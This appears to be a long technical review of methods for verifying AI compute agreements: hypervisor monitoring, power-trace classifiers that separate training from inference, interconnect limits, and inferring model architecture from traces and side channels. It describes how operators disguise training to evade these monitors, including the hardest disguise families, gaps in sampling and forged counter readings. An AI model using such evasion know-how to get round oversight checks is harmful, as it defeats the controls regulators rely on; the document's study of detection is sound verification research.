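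Jain and colleagues see some promise in making an untrusted system supply evidence that others can check. Their example is InkTag, which protects applications from a hostile operating system. When the operating system changes an application's address tables, it must report which application request the change serves. The hypervisor then checks that the change is in the right place and that the memory contents match stored hashes. An AI operator could similarly file hashes of the code, data and starting parameters for each job. The hashes alone would prove nothing, but they would commit the operator to an account that the verifier could test by rerunning the job.

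### Trusted tools on a second machine

Jain and colleagues call the fourth technique process outgrafting. The monitoring program runs in a second virtual machine, out of an intruder's reach, and reads the memory of the first.

Virtuoso builds such programs from recordings. To make one that lists processes, a programmer writes a short program that gets the list through the operating system's public functions, and marks where the result is stored in memory. Virtuoso runs this program in a clean guest and logs every instruction the whole machine executes. It works backwards from the marked result to find the instructions that contributed to it, adds the branches that determined whether those instructions ran, and discards the rest. It translates the remaining instructions into a program for the second machine. This program reads from the monitored guest's memory but writes only to a private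 copy, so it does not disturb the guest.

Because this method works from recordings of a running program, the programmer doesn't need to know how the operating system stores its processes. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues made six programs each for Windows, Linux and Haiku. They included Haiku as a fairer test, because they did not know its internals. The main weakness is that a recording contains only the path the program took on that run. Their process lister for Windows was unreliable when they built it from one recording and fairly reliable when they merged twelve.

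Fu and Lin's VMST, described in *Space Traveling across VM*, avoids this weakness by keeping all the code. It runs a complete trusted copy of the guest's operating system in the second machine, along with ordinary tools such as `ps`. When `ps` makes a system call to get information about processes, VMST redirects the necessary reads to the monitored guest's memory.

Redirecting only those reads is difficult. The trusted operating system keeps its return addresses in a region called the stack, and would crash if VMST redirected reads of it. If an interrupt arrives during a system call, VMST has to suspend redirection until the interrupt ends. It must also never load code from the untrusted guest. Fu and Lin tested VMST with 15 common tools on 20 versions of Linux and measured an average overhead of 9.3 times for the tools.

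Trusted code can still read false data. Virtuoso's process lister did not use the guest's code, so it found processes that a rootkit had hidden by altering that code. But it would miss a process that a rootkit had removed from the guest's process list.

The nearest method for AI workloads is re-execution, in which the verifier reruns declared work and compares the outcome with what the operator reported. On a trusted machine, this resembles VMST, which applies trusted code to untrusted data, except that the operator supplies the code as well as the data and only the machine belongs to the verifier. A match is good evidence that the declared job gives the declared result, but it does not rule out undeclared jobs.

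Re-execution can also narrow the range of explanations for an outside measurement. Kimpson and colleagues model a chip's power as P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t), where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses, and P₀ is the power used by everything else. The operator can change r through the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values being multiplied. A few high-energy operations can therefore produce the same power trace as many low-energy ones.

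One study used measurements on A100 GPUs to calculate how much hidden computation a power meter could fail to exclude. The worst case was 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to match the expected energy hid at least 0.41 times that full-speed capacity. When the verifier could re-execute the declared work, and several other restrictions applied, the bound fell to 0.059. A power trace has already lost much of the information the verifier wants, whereas a hypervisor has complete data from a guest's memory and lacks only the interpretation.

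### Lists of approved code

Patagonix identifies programs without decoding the operating system's records of them. It marks pages of memory as non-executable, so the processor passes control to the hypervisor the first time a program tries to run code from a page. The hypervisor compares the page with a database of approved programs. Removing a malicious process from the process list doesn't hide it from Patagonix, because the process still has to execute code to do anything.

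The method assumes that an administrator can judge in advance which code is safe. Approved code may also do unapproved things if an intruder changes the data that controls it. For instance, many operating systems store the addresses of some functions among ordinary data, where an intruder may be able to replace them. Jain and colleagues also raise a privacy problem. Patagonix looks up hashes in an outside database, which reveals what programs a guest is running. An AI company would object to sending out hashes of its research code for the same reason.

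An AI agreement could approve certain software and require chips to attest that they run nothing else. In practice, compilers generate new GPU kernels for new models and input sizes, so the verifier would need to approve the compiler instead of each kernel. A more serious obstacle is that what AI software does depends so much on its data and settings. All five runs of the learning-rate search would pass, for example, because they use the same code. Knowing that a cluster runs only approved software is most informative when the cluster has a narrow purpose, such as serving existing models, because the list of approved software can then leave out software for training.

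### Robust signatures

In *Robust Signatures for Kernel Data Structures*, Dolan-Gavitt, Srivastava and colleagues observed that hand-written signatures often rely on features the operating system does not need. For example, a process runs equally well under another name, so a signature that depends on the program name is easy to evade. To find features an intruder could not change so freely, they recorded which fields of a record the operating system commonly used, then altered the values in those fields to see which ones the operating system needed. The signature consisted of these essential fields, with limits on their values. A rootkit that changes its record enough to escape the signature also makes the record unusable by the operating system.

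Jain and colleagues formally define a robust signature as one that identifies every memory location that the operating system could use as a given type of record. Such a signature has no false negatives, though it may match some locations that do not hold a record of that type.

The equivalent for training would be a feature that an operator cannot remove without stopping the model from learning. The arithmetic of the backward pass is an obvious candidate.

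Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common and legitimate technique, removes much of this arithmetic. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the thin matrices have rank 8, the layer has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Much smaller multiplications replace the large XᵀG. GWᵀ remains, but because W is square, it has the same shape as the forward multiplication.

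Some training methods have no backward pass. They change the parameters slightly at random, run the forward pass, and use the resulting loss to determine the direction of the update. These methods are usually much less efficient for large models, but they count as training under the draft treaty's definition.

The other candidate is the optimiser step's memory traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this step most distinguished training in their recordings. They expect memory speed to limit it, which would explain why the current falls while it runs. If Adam keeps everything in 32-bit numbers, it reads four numbers per parameter (the parameter, its gradient and two running averages) and writes three back, moving 28 bytes. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that is 112 gigabytes per step, which takes an H200 at least 23 milliseconds at its peak memory speed of 4.8 terabytes a second. With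 LoRA and 20 million trainable parameters, the same calculation gives 0.56 gigabytes and about 0.12 milliseconds.

An operator can also split the update into smaller pieces or run it on the host's processor. Engineers already use the host's processor this way to save GPU memory. The gradients then have to cross the link between the GPU and the host, so a verifier would need to watch that link as well.

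Neither candidate is robust in the strict sense. Breaking an essential field makes a process descriptor useless, while disguising training generally slows it down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. An operator might accept that for a small secret project, but it would be a serious disadvantage in a race to build the largest model. LoRA also restricts which changes to the model are possible.

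The change in the parameters is the only feature of training that no disguise can remove. A verifier could detect it by comparing hashes of the parameters before and after the work, but would need access to memory and confidence that the operator has not trained another copy elsewhere.

### An experiment has no record in memory

A robust signature for processes is possible because Linux needs the process descriptor to run a process. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 records of 231 types in the core of one running Linux system. Linux uses these records for scheduling, memory management, and input and output.

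Accelerator memory has no standard structure that represents an experiment. It holds parameters, gradients and intermediate results in blocks, and software on the host tracks what each block contains. The GPU can execute two runs without any record that one is the baseline for the other. If such a record exists, it is probably in a file on another machine or in a researcher's notes, so searching GPU memory with a better signature will not find it. A model is easier to locate because its parameters must be in memory when it runs, though no universal label marks them as a model.

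Methods that compare events may therefore carry over better than methods that search for records. *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior*, by Srivastava, Singh and Giffin, describes a monitor called Wizard that does not rely on any of the guest's data. Its hypervisor observes programs' requests to the operating system and the hardware accesses that follow. Wizard checks whether each type of request leads to the same accesses as in a clean system. It detected a program that secretly recorded keystrokes, because the recording required hardware accesses that normal keyboard handling does not. The monitoring slowed applications by 0 to 25%.

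On an inference cluster, a verifier could compare the requests that arrive over the network with the work on the chips. Each prompt should lead to a prefill, and each token of the answer should require a pass through the model, allowing for batching and cached results. Computation far beyond what the requests require would need an explanation. But an AI agent doing research could pass this check, because its requests are genuine and the cluster serves them normally.

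## Telling training from inference and other work

Of all the levels of claim, outside measurements have come closest to establishing the workload class. Researchers had some relevant experience, because they had already spent years identifying programs on supercomputers by their power use.

One motive for identifying programs from hardware measurements was to detect misuse. In 2014, researchers used a U.S. National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. Job logs often record only a program's file name, so they are of limited help in catching this. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) instead measured the current drawn by a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 120 times a second, while it ran scientific benchmarks. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and trained a classifier to identify the program.

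The results varied a lot between programs. The classifier made no mistakes on three of the ten. For one equation solver, its recall (the share of the program's windows that it recognised) was 3%. For a sorting program, its recall was 100% but its precision was only 17%, so most of the windows it labelled as sorting came from other programs. It easily confused programs whose current stayed nearly flat. Copos and Peisert did not consider users who deliberately disguise their work.

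In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment on an IBM server with meters at the wall socket. They wanted to help a scheduler fit jobs to the available electricity, so their users had no reason to hide their work either. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98% for one version of the benchmarks and 85% for a version that divides the work among processors differently. In a preliminary test, they also told the two versions apart with a score of 88%. The power trace may therefore depend on how a program is written as well as on what it computes.

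*Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads* (Granados, Probst and colleagues) divides power traces into phases and matches each phase to a known program. *Minos* (2026) groups GPU workloads by the size and frequency of their power spikes, for power management.

### Why the classes look different

Average load is a poor guide to whether a GPU is training. One measure of load is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. Training has a high arithmetic intensity overall, but so do prefill and image recognition in large batches. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work, chosen as difficult cases, on an H100, and 101 of them fell within training's range.

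Training on a token should use about three times as much energy as running the model forward on it, because training adds a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint on anyone who wants to hide training. But to use this difference directly, a verifier would have to know how many tokens the chip processed, because training on a million tokens may use about as much energy as a forward pass on three million.

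The order of events is more informative. On a single GPU, the current is high and fairly flat during the forward and backward passes, then dips during the optimiser step, and the cycle repeats. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the phases differed most clearly in variations below 200 Hz.

When many GPUs train together, their power draw also falls while they exchange gradients. Kimpson and colleagues model this drop as about 30%, based on published measurements. A single A100 doesn't pause for this exchange, and its draw of about 370 watts varied by only a few watts with the rhythm of training.

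Decode is also repetitive, but its steps vary in length because requests continually join and leave the batch. Kimpson and colleagues therefore expect no steady rhythm, though they have not checked their model of inference power against real traces.

### Building the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes nine NVML readings every second and groups them into windows, usually 30 seconds long, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. The program calculates 166 features from the 270 readings in each 30-second window.

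Most of the features are simple statistics, such as the mean, spread and maximum of each metric. Others describe change over time. For example, the autocorrelation of power at a lag of five seconds measures how closely each power reading resembles the one five seconds earlier, and is high if the work repeats at that interval. Other features measure how fast memory use rises in the first 30 seconds and how often the GPU switches between busy and idle.

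The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether memory use rose by more than a certain amount, and then assigns a label. The trees differ because the software builds each one from a different random sample of the data and features. The forest combines their results into a probability. Simpler methods did worse. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached 89.8% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for the forest. The useful information therefore seems to lie partly in combinations of features.

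In the version proposed for deployment, one forest classifies work as AI or other, and a second classifies the AI work as training or inference. This avoids a problem with a single three-way choice, which can label work "other" when it is probably AI. For example, a classifier that assigns probabilities of 33% to training, 32% to inference and 35% to other work would label the work "other", despite a 65% probability that it is AI.

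The two forests also use different features. Absolute levels of power and memory help separate AI from other work, but they depend on the GPU and the model, and an operator can adjust them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore removed these levels from the second forest, which relies on the shape and rhythm of the readings.

Neighbouring windows share half their readings, so splitting the windows at random would put nearly identical examples in both the training and test data. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from one run in the same set. They also held out entire GPU models and types of disguise to estimate how well the classifier would do on ones absent from its training data.

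### Results from the chip's own readings

The data came from 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The 98.2% accuracy is for 30-second windows from all nine models together, and shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

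A classifier trained on one GPU model did not always work on another. Accuracy stayed above 90% when both were data-centre GPUs, but often fell below 50% when the classifier was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-centre one. When classifiers were trained on eight GPU models and tested on the ninth, accuracy was over 99% with the B200 as the test GPU and 100% with each of the other eight.

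This is a good result for new hardware, but it is probably weaker evidence about new programs. On the laptop GPU, a classifier trained and tested on different workloads from that GPU reached 95.1%, while one trained on the other eight GPU models reached 100%. The second classifier had more training data, which may have included the programs in the test, since many of the workloads ran on several GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari instead held whole programs out of training, using only undisguised work, the average accuracy was 97.6%.

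Disguised training was harder to detect. The researchers developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. A classifier trained only on ordinary work missed one family completely. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every further run that used that disguise.

A more realistic test uses disguises the verifier has not anticipated. For each family of disguises, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on all the other families and tested it on the one left out. The average detection rate was 95.2% for disguises designed without access to the classifier. Including two families designed with access to an earlier version lowered the average to 92.2%. The rate was below 90% for five of the 20 families and 42.6% for the hardest.

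An operator who wants to hide training will look for the disguise that works best, so the worst case matters more than the average. The hardest family to detect involved a single GPU, while disguised training across several GPUs was detected at least 99.6% of the time. That is encouraging for rules about large models, but the largest machine tested had only eight GPUs. The tests also left out inference for many users at once, which is much of what a commercial inference cluster does.

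Measuring power at the wall socket might catch some of what NVML misses, because several of the disguises kept the host's CPU busy, which NVML does not measure. On the desktop machine, these jobs drew 180 to 230 watts beyond the GPU's own power use, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

### Results from the supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp's five-second recordings of one H200 are much more detailed. The 930 undisguised recordings cover 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. They recorded each language model ten times doing inference and ten times doing each of three kinds of training. Their classifier is also a two-stage random forest. Its 30 features are mainly the shares of the signal's strength in different frequency bands, and none depends on the absolute size of the current.

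The classifier chose correctly between training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time on language models absent from its training data. Guessing "training" for every recording would have been correct 55% of the time. The researchers set up inference to resemble training closely, with the same model and batch size, so the classifier could not rely on differences between models.

Two features of the experiment's design limit how far the result applies to a working cluster. The inference recordings contain only forward passes like those of prefill, and no decode. Decode spends much of its time waiting for memory, as the optimiser step does, so a classifier that relies on the optimiser step to identify training might have more trouble ruling out decode than prefill. The researchers also adjusted the training work so that every five-second recording contains at least one complete optimiser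 step. In a large training run, a five-second window might fall between two optimiser steps.

They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise in turn, after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the hardest, the 95% interval for the average detection rate over the 17 language models was 48% to 88%. The interval is wide because the results differed between models.

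The trouble with the hardest disguise was that the optimiser step took up only about 1% of the recording. Features calculated over all five seconds barely changed. Gargiulo and Kulp added what they call a rescue rule, which looks for the step directly. It measures the strength of the current in a moving window of 20 milliseconds, finds the lowest point, and compares it with the median for the recording:

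depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

A flat signal gives a depth near 0. The hardest disguise typically gave a depth of about 0.68. An idle or slowed GPU also produces a dip, so the rule checks that more than half of the signal's strength within the dip is below 10,000 cycles a second, as it is during an optimiser step. If the dip passes both tests, the rule changes the label from inference to training.

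With this rule, detection of the hardest disguise rose to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth so that the rule would not mislabel any of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings. When they set the depth using some of the recordings and tested the rule on others, it raised the false alarm rate by about 2.5 percentage points for the classifier that had not been trained on the disguise. They also designed the rule for this disguise and applied it only there, so even that classifier benefited from their knowledge of what to look for.

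Gargiulo and Kulp think faster measurement makes hiding harder, and they may be right, but comparing the 48–88% with Rahman and Tajdari's 42.6% doesn't establish this. The GPUs, the models and the details of the disguises differed, and the attacker in the earlier study had examined a version of the classifier. A fair test would record the same disguised runs with both instruments. A monitor trained only on the declared work, like Kimpson's, needs no examples of disguises.

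### When training is rare

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms when training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of the windows that contained training, but it also flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training.

Suppose a verifier uses the classifier on a cluster where 1% of windows are training. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 are training, and the classifier flags about 99 of them. It also flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303. So about 99 of the 402 alarms, or one in four, are correct.

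In general, if π is the share of windows that are training, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the study, where training made up more than half of the windows, 97.4% of the alarms were correct. If training made up 0.1% of windows, only about 3% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct.

The number of false alarms is also a practical problem. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs produces 2.88 million separate 30-second windows a day. If the cluster ran only permitted inference, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would still produce about 88,000 false alarms a day, too many for any inspectorate to follow up individually.

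The verifier can raise the forest's probability threshold for counting a window as training. If 1% of windows are training and recall stays the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11% for nine in ten alarms to be correct. Recall would probably fall, however, starting with the training windows that looked most like inference. A high threshold therefore suits a cloud provider that does not want to accuse its customers, while a regulator looking for covert training may prefer to accept more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari suggest adjusting the threshold in this way.

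### Adding up evidence from many windows

A verifier can base its decision on many windows, because a large training run lasts for days or months and produces thousands of them.

If errors in different windows were independent, the verifier could avoid most false alarms by waiting for three alarms in a row before acting. The chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 1 in 35,000, while the chance of flagging all three windows of a training run would still be 96.7%. If 1% of the work were training, more than 99% of these triple alarms would be correct.

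Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A classifier may flag an inference job because its batch size gives it a rhythm like training's, and the job will have the same rhythm in the next window. In the extreme case, 3.06% of permitted jobs trigger an alarm every time and the rest never do. Waiting for three alarms would then leave the share of false alarms at three in four.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a whole facility's power and examined repeated windows. In a single five-minute window, their detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1%. To combine windows over a day, they compared each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows in which inference had replaced the main training run. The p-value is roughly the share of those windows that scored at least as high. They converted each p-value, p, into a multiplier, 1/(2√p), and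 kept a running product of the multipliers.

A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the running product by 5, one with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 0.64 multiplies it by about 0.6. The test raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, so five consecutive windows at p = 0.01, or 25 minutes, are enough. If no large run is under way and the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the test gave three false alarms.

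The test also helped against disguised training. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the test still detected 87% of these runs within a day. More time would not have helped detect most of the rest, because each simulated run kept the same underlying rhythm all day, and at some rhythms the disguise worked in nearly every window. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence of training did not grow on average over time.

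Correlated false alarms could be a bigger problem in a real facility than in the simulation. Servers that do only prefill, or that evaluate models in bulk, may repeat the same passes in step for hours. On a single A100, the chip's power management produced an oscillation of about 0.4 cycles a second whenever the load varied. Sources like these would persist from one window to the next and would break the assumption behind the 1 in 1,000 guarantee. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from the facility's own recordings, but the verifier would need to be sure that nobody was training during those recordings.

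### Limiting the links instead

An agreement could also limit interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which groups of chips can exchange data. This would make large-scale training impractical on some clusters, so the verifier would have less need to recognise it there.

Scher and Thiergart proposed limiting traffic between pods, their term for groups of chips with fast internal links, because training needs far more traffic than inference. In one example, they estimated that distributed training would need about 13.1 megabytes a second between pods, and inference about 85 kilobytes. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second in each direction would allow the inference but slow the training about a hundredfold. Loading the model would also take about 75 days under that limit, so they suggest network equipment that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours.

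Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two machines with two A100s each. Training an 8-billion-parameter model across both machines produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second, as did training a smaller model with a different architecture. A 70-billion-parameter model answering text questions produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images produced the most inference traffic, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second, and generating video produced less. Once the models had loaded, all inference traffic stayed below 1 megabyte a second, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose as a hard limit.

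They also tried DiLoCo, a training method designed to need little communication. Each machine trains its own copy of the model, and the machines combine their changes only occasionally (every 500 steps in this test). Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which were still easy to distinguish from inference.

Detecting this kind of training is easier than preventing it with a speed limit. Under a limit of 1 megabyte a second, sending 10 terabytes would take almost four months, but sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. The limit would delay the DiLoCo run but not prevent it.

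The right limit also depends on the size of the pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 modern GPUs serving a large language model might need about 1.4 megabytes a second for its tokens, which is above the limit that suited their two-GPU machines. Training the same model would need about 100,000 times as much, so the limit could be much higher and still block ordinary training. But each increase also makes it easier to use training methods like DiLoCo, which need less bandwidth.

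Their prototype is not secure. The operator runs the monitoring software on its own machines and could falsify the results. The monitor also samples only every 15 seconds, so somebody could time short transfers to fall between samples. A second alarm, triggered by more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, was meant to catch those. A limiter built into the network hardware would be harder to get around. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, the company that provided the H200 for Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, has built a prototype of one.

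Reinforcement learning poses a more basic difficulty. A model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the results are used to adjust the model's parameters. Most of the computation can be inference, which the limit is designed to allow, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a limit would stop such training. It also complicates classification, because the correct label for most of the windows would be "inference" even though the purpose is to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that rules may no longer be able to rely on the distinction between training and inference as the two become more alike.

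A limit on links between pods does not restrict training inside a pod. This matters more for a rule about research than for a ban on training the largest models, because a lot of research consists of small experiments. All five runs of the learning-rate search could take place at full speed inside a single pod, with almost no traffic leaving it.

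## Identifying the model

A perfect record of workload classes would show that a chip was serving a model, but not which one. Identifying the model can mean identifying its architecture, its weights or its lineage. The architecture is the plan of the model's computation, including the number of layers and their widths. The weights are the values of its parameters. The lineage is its history, in particular whether training started from an existing model. A company can keep a product name when it changes the weights, so the name alone doesn't identify the model.

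Different rules depend on different aspects of a model. A limit on model size concerns the architecture, while a rule that companies test a model before deploying it concerns the weights. The draft treaty's lower cap on further training of existing models depends on lineage.

Evidence about a model's architecture, its weights or the model it derives from is often not evidence about the other two. Two companies that follow the same published design but start from different random numbers get models with the same architecture and unrelated weights. In distillation, a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, so the small model derives from the large one but has a different architecture.

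### From a launch trace to an architecture

Architecture is the easiest of the three to recover, if the verifier has a complete and honest launch trace that includes matrix shapes. Kimpson used a test model with 8 layers, a width of 1,024 and 168 million parameters. Suppose a model of this size is answering 16 requests at once, producing one token for each. If it has the standard transformer design, each pass would contain these multiplications:

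| Data | Parameter matrix | Parameters | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 1,024 | 1,024 × 3,072 | 3.1 million | Prepares the inputs to attention |
| 16 × 1,024 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1.0 million | Combines the results of attention |
| 16 × 1,024 | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 million | First feed-forward matrix |
| 16 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4.2 million | Second feed-forward matrix |

Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, runs between the first two multiplications. It uses the key-value cache and has no parameter matrix of its own.

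The verifier first separates data from parameters. As requests arrive and finish, the 16 changes to 15 or 20 while the other numbers stay the same, so the fixed numbers describe the parameters.

The sequence of four multiplications occurs eight times, which again suggests eight layers. One multiplication with a different shape follows. The width is the size of the data that passes from one layer to the next, here 1,024 numbers per token. The data has size 4,096 only inside the feed-forward part of a layer, so 4,096 can't be the width.

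The batch size is the number of rows of data, 16, unless the serving software has padded the batch. In prefill and training, each row is a token instead of a request, so the verifier needs another clue to find the batch size. A pass with 8,192 rows could hold eight sequences of 1,024 tokens or four of 2,048. Attention compares tokens only within a sequence, so its arithmetic for each sequence grows with the square of the sequence's length. The first case has 8 × 1,024², or about 8.4 million, pairs of tokens, and the second has about 16.8 million. The GPU kernel for attention does about twice as much work in the second case, even though every multiplication by a parameter matrix is the same size in both.

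Some models use a mixture of experts, in which a layer has several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A small matrix called the router determines which ones. If the router is 1,024 × 8, the layer has eight experts. If 512 tokens enter the layer and the experts together process 1,024 rows, each token goes to two experts. Counting the experts' launches is a less reliable way to find the number of experts, because an expert that receives no tokens may not run.

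An accurate trace from one chip can still mislead, because large models are usually spread over several GPUs. If four GPUs each hold a quarter of every matrix in the example, both feed-forward matrices on each chip are 1,024 × 1,024, and the model appears much narrower than it is. If the GPUs divide up the layers instead, each trace contains only two of the eight layers. The verifier has to combine traces from all the chips and use the communication between chips to work out how the operator split the model.

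### Where the other 67 million parameters are

The four matrices in the table hold 12 × 1,024² parameters per layer, so eight layers hold about 101 million. That leaves about 67 million of the 168 million to explain.

Most of the rest is probably in the vocabulary, the list of tokens that the model can read and write. A language model converts text into data for the first layer using a table with one row of numbers for each token. After the last layer, another table of the same size is used to score how likely each token is to come next. Some models use the same table for both.

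A shared table with 65,536 rows would hold 65,536 × 1,024 parameters, or 67.1 million, and so would two separate tables with 32,768 rows each. Either way, the total is 167.8 million, which rounds to 168 million.

The size of the multiplication after the eighth layer would distinguish one shared table from two. With one shared table, the parameter matrix is 1,024 × 65,536, and the multiplication takes about 134 million operations per token. With two, the matrix is 1,024 × 32,768, and the multiplication takes about 67 million. Memory use would not help, since the tables take up the same space in both cases. Traffic from the first table would not help either, because the chip fetches only the rows for the tokens it is processing.

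If the verifier knows only the total, the width and the number of layers, another design is possible. Many recent models use a gated feed-forward part with three matrices instead of two. If all three had 1,024 × 4,096 parameters, eight layers would hold 134.2 million, leaving 33.6 million for a single shared table of 32,768 rows, and the total would again be 167.8 million. The verifier cannot distinguish this design from the one with two tables by the last multiplication, but can by the extra feed-forward matrix in each layer. The parameter count, the number most often quoted about a model, therefore fits at least three designs here.

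### Checking a size without the full architecture

Sometimes a verifier only needs to know whether a model is above or below some size, and timing alone can give a rough upper limit on its size. When a chip decodes for a single user, it reads each parameter once per pass, and the bytes it reads can't exceed its memory bandwidth multiplied by the time the pass takes. At 4.8 terabytes a second, a chip can read at most 48 gigabytes in a 10-millisecond pass, enough for 24 billion two-byte parameters or 96 billion half-byte ones.

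The true number is likely to be below this ceiling. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) notes that the narrow matrix multiplications typical of decode usually don't use the full memory bandwidth, and corrects its predictions for this. An operator can also make a model look larger by adding delays, but cannot make a pass finish faster than the memory bandwidth allows. For a mixture-of-experts model, the ceiling covers only the experts in use.

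Performance counters allow a more precise check. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test claims about a model's size. One useful count is the number of bytes loaded for the first matrix multiplication in each layer. In a standard layer of width d, the weight matrix has 3d² parameters, which take up 6d² bytes at two bytes each. A reading of 6.3 million bytes therefore implies a width of about 1,024. The formula has to change with the design, because the matrix is smaller in models where several of a token's queries share the same keys and values.

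The code published with *Wave* searches for a model that would match the counters but break the claimed limit. If it finds one, the claim fails. The tests of a minimum size cover GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on two consumer GPUs and the H100. They simulate a case where a cloud customer pays for a large model and suspects that the provider is running a smaller one. For each model, the researchers set the claimed minimum at 75% of the true size, where the search should find no violation, and at 125%, where it should find one. The tested models are therefore well above or below the limit, and two different models of the same size would both pass the same test.

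A maximum size is harder to check, because an operator can split a large multiplication into smaller ones. For example, four multiplications by 1,024 × 1,024 matrices can replace one by a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix. The total arithmetic stays the same, so the verifier can still find the true size by recognising that the pieces belong together. Xu and colleagues tested 14 arrangements, ten of which split between one and five layers at random. All 14 used the same batch size and widths, so the tests don't show how well the method handles splits in larger or less regular models.

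The slowdown that Rahman and Tajdari report for WAVE rules out continuous use, but a verifier could profile a sample of requests. Even at the highest reported slowdown, where a request takes 54 times as long, profiling one request in 1,000 would add only about 5% to the total work. However, the operator's software can detect when the profiler is running. An operator with its own data centre could switch to the declared model for those requests or forge the counter readings.

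### Architecture from side channels

Attackers have recovered model architectures without help from the owner's software. As Kimpson and colleagues recount, Hu and colleagues recovered architectures and hyperparameters in 2020 by observing traffic between a GPU and its memory, and Maia and colleagues did the same in 2022 from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Other researchers used power readings, counters or timing available to a program sharing the GPU with its target.

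More recent work has extended the range of such attacks. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues presented a "long-range and scalable" way to snoop on a model's architecture through a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. The same year, Horváth and colleagues published *Kraken*, which covers attacks on neural networks from close to the hardware and from a distance. Gargiulo and Kulp cite these two studies and Maia's as evidence that physical side channels can reveal architectures and weights.

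This is encouraging for a verifier, because inspectors could get closer to the hardware than most attackers. They could also check whether the signal fits the operator's declaration, which is easier than recovering an architecture from nothing. But Kimpson and colleagues say this evidence comes from non-adversarial settings. The owner of a stolen model wants to run it efficiently and usually doesn't know that anyone is measuring the signal, whereas an operator breaking an agreement can split, pad or slow its work to make the signal misleading.

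An observer who infers sizes from how long each operation takes also needs measurements from the same kind of chip. In *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023), multiplying 64 rows of data by a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, which matches the width of GPT-3, reached about half of the theoretical speed on an NVIDIA A100 but less than a quarter on an AMD MI210. An observer who assumed the same efficiency on both chips would misjudge the size of the work by about a factor of two.

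The verifier could try to name a model without first working out its architecture, but would need a method that can also report that the model matches none of its training examples. A secret model is by definition missing from those examples. Gargiulo and Kulp's public recordings could be used to train a classifier, since they cover 17 language models with between 4 and 21 billion parameters. However, an ordinary classifier trained on them would label any other model as one of those 17.

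### Why a base model and its fine-tuned versions look alike

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example to follow instructions or to answer medical questions. It normally changes the values of the parameters but not their shapes, so the base model and its fine-tuned versions run the same GPU kernels in the same order. If they process batches of the same size and generate answers of the same length, their launch traces will match.

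*Forecasting LLM Inference Performance via Hardware-Agnostic Analytical Modeling* (2025) describes LIFE, a program that calculates a model's use of memory and arithmetic from its sequence of operations, without loading any weights or running the model. The weights therefore matter little to the load on the hardware, and the quantities LIFE predicts can't identify them.

Some operators who use low-rank adaptation keep the thin trained matrices separate so that one base model can serve many customers. The trace then contains extra narrow multiplications, and their size gives the rank. If the operator instead adds the product of the thin matrices to the original weights before running the model, the trace has no extra multiplications. The same model can also produce different traces if the operator changes the compiler or stores the weights in a different number format.

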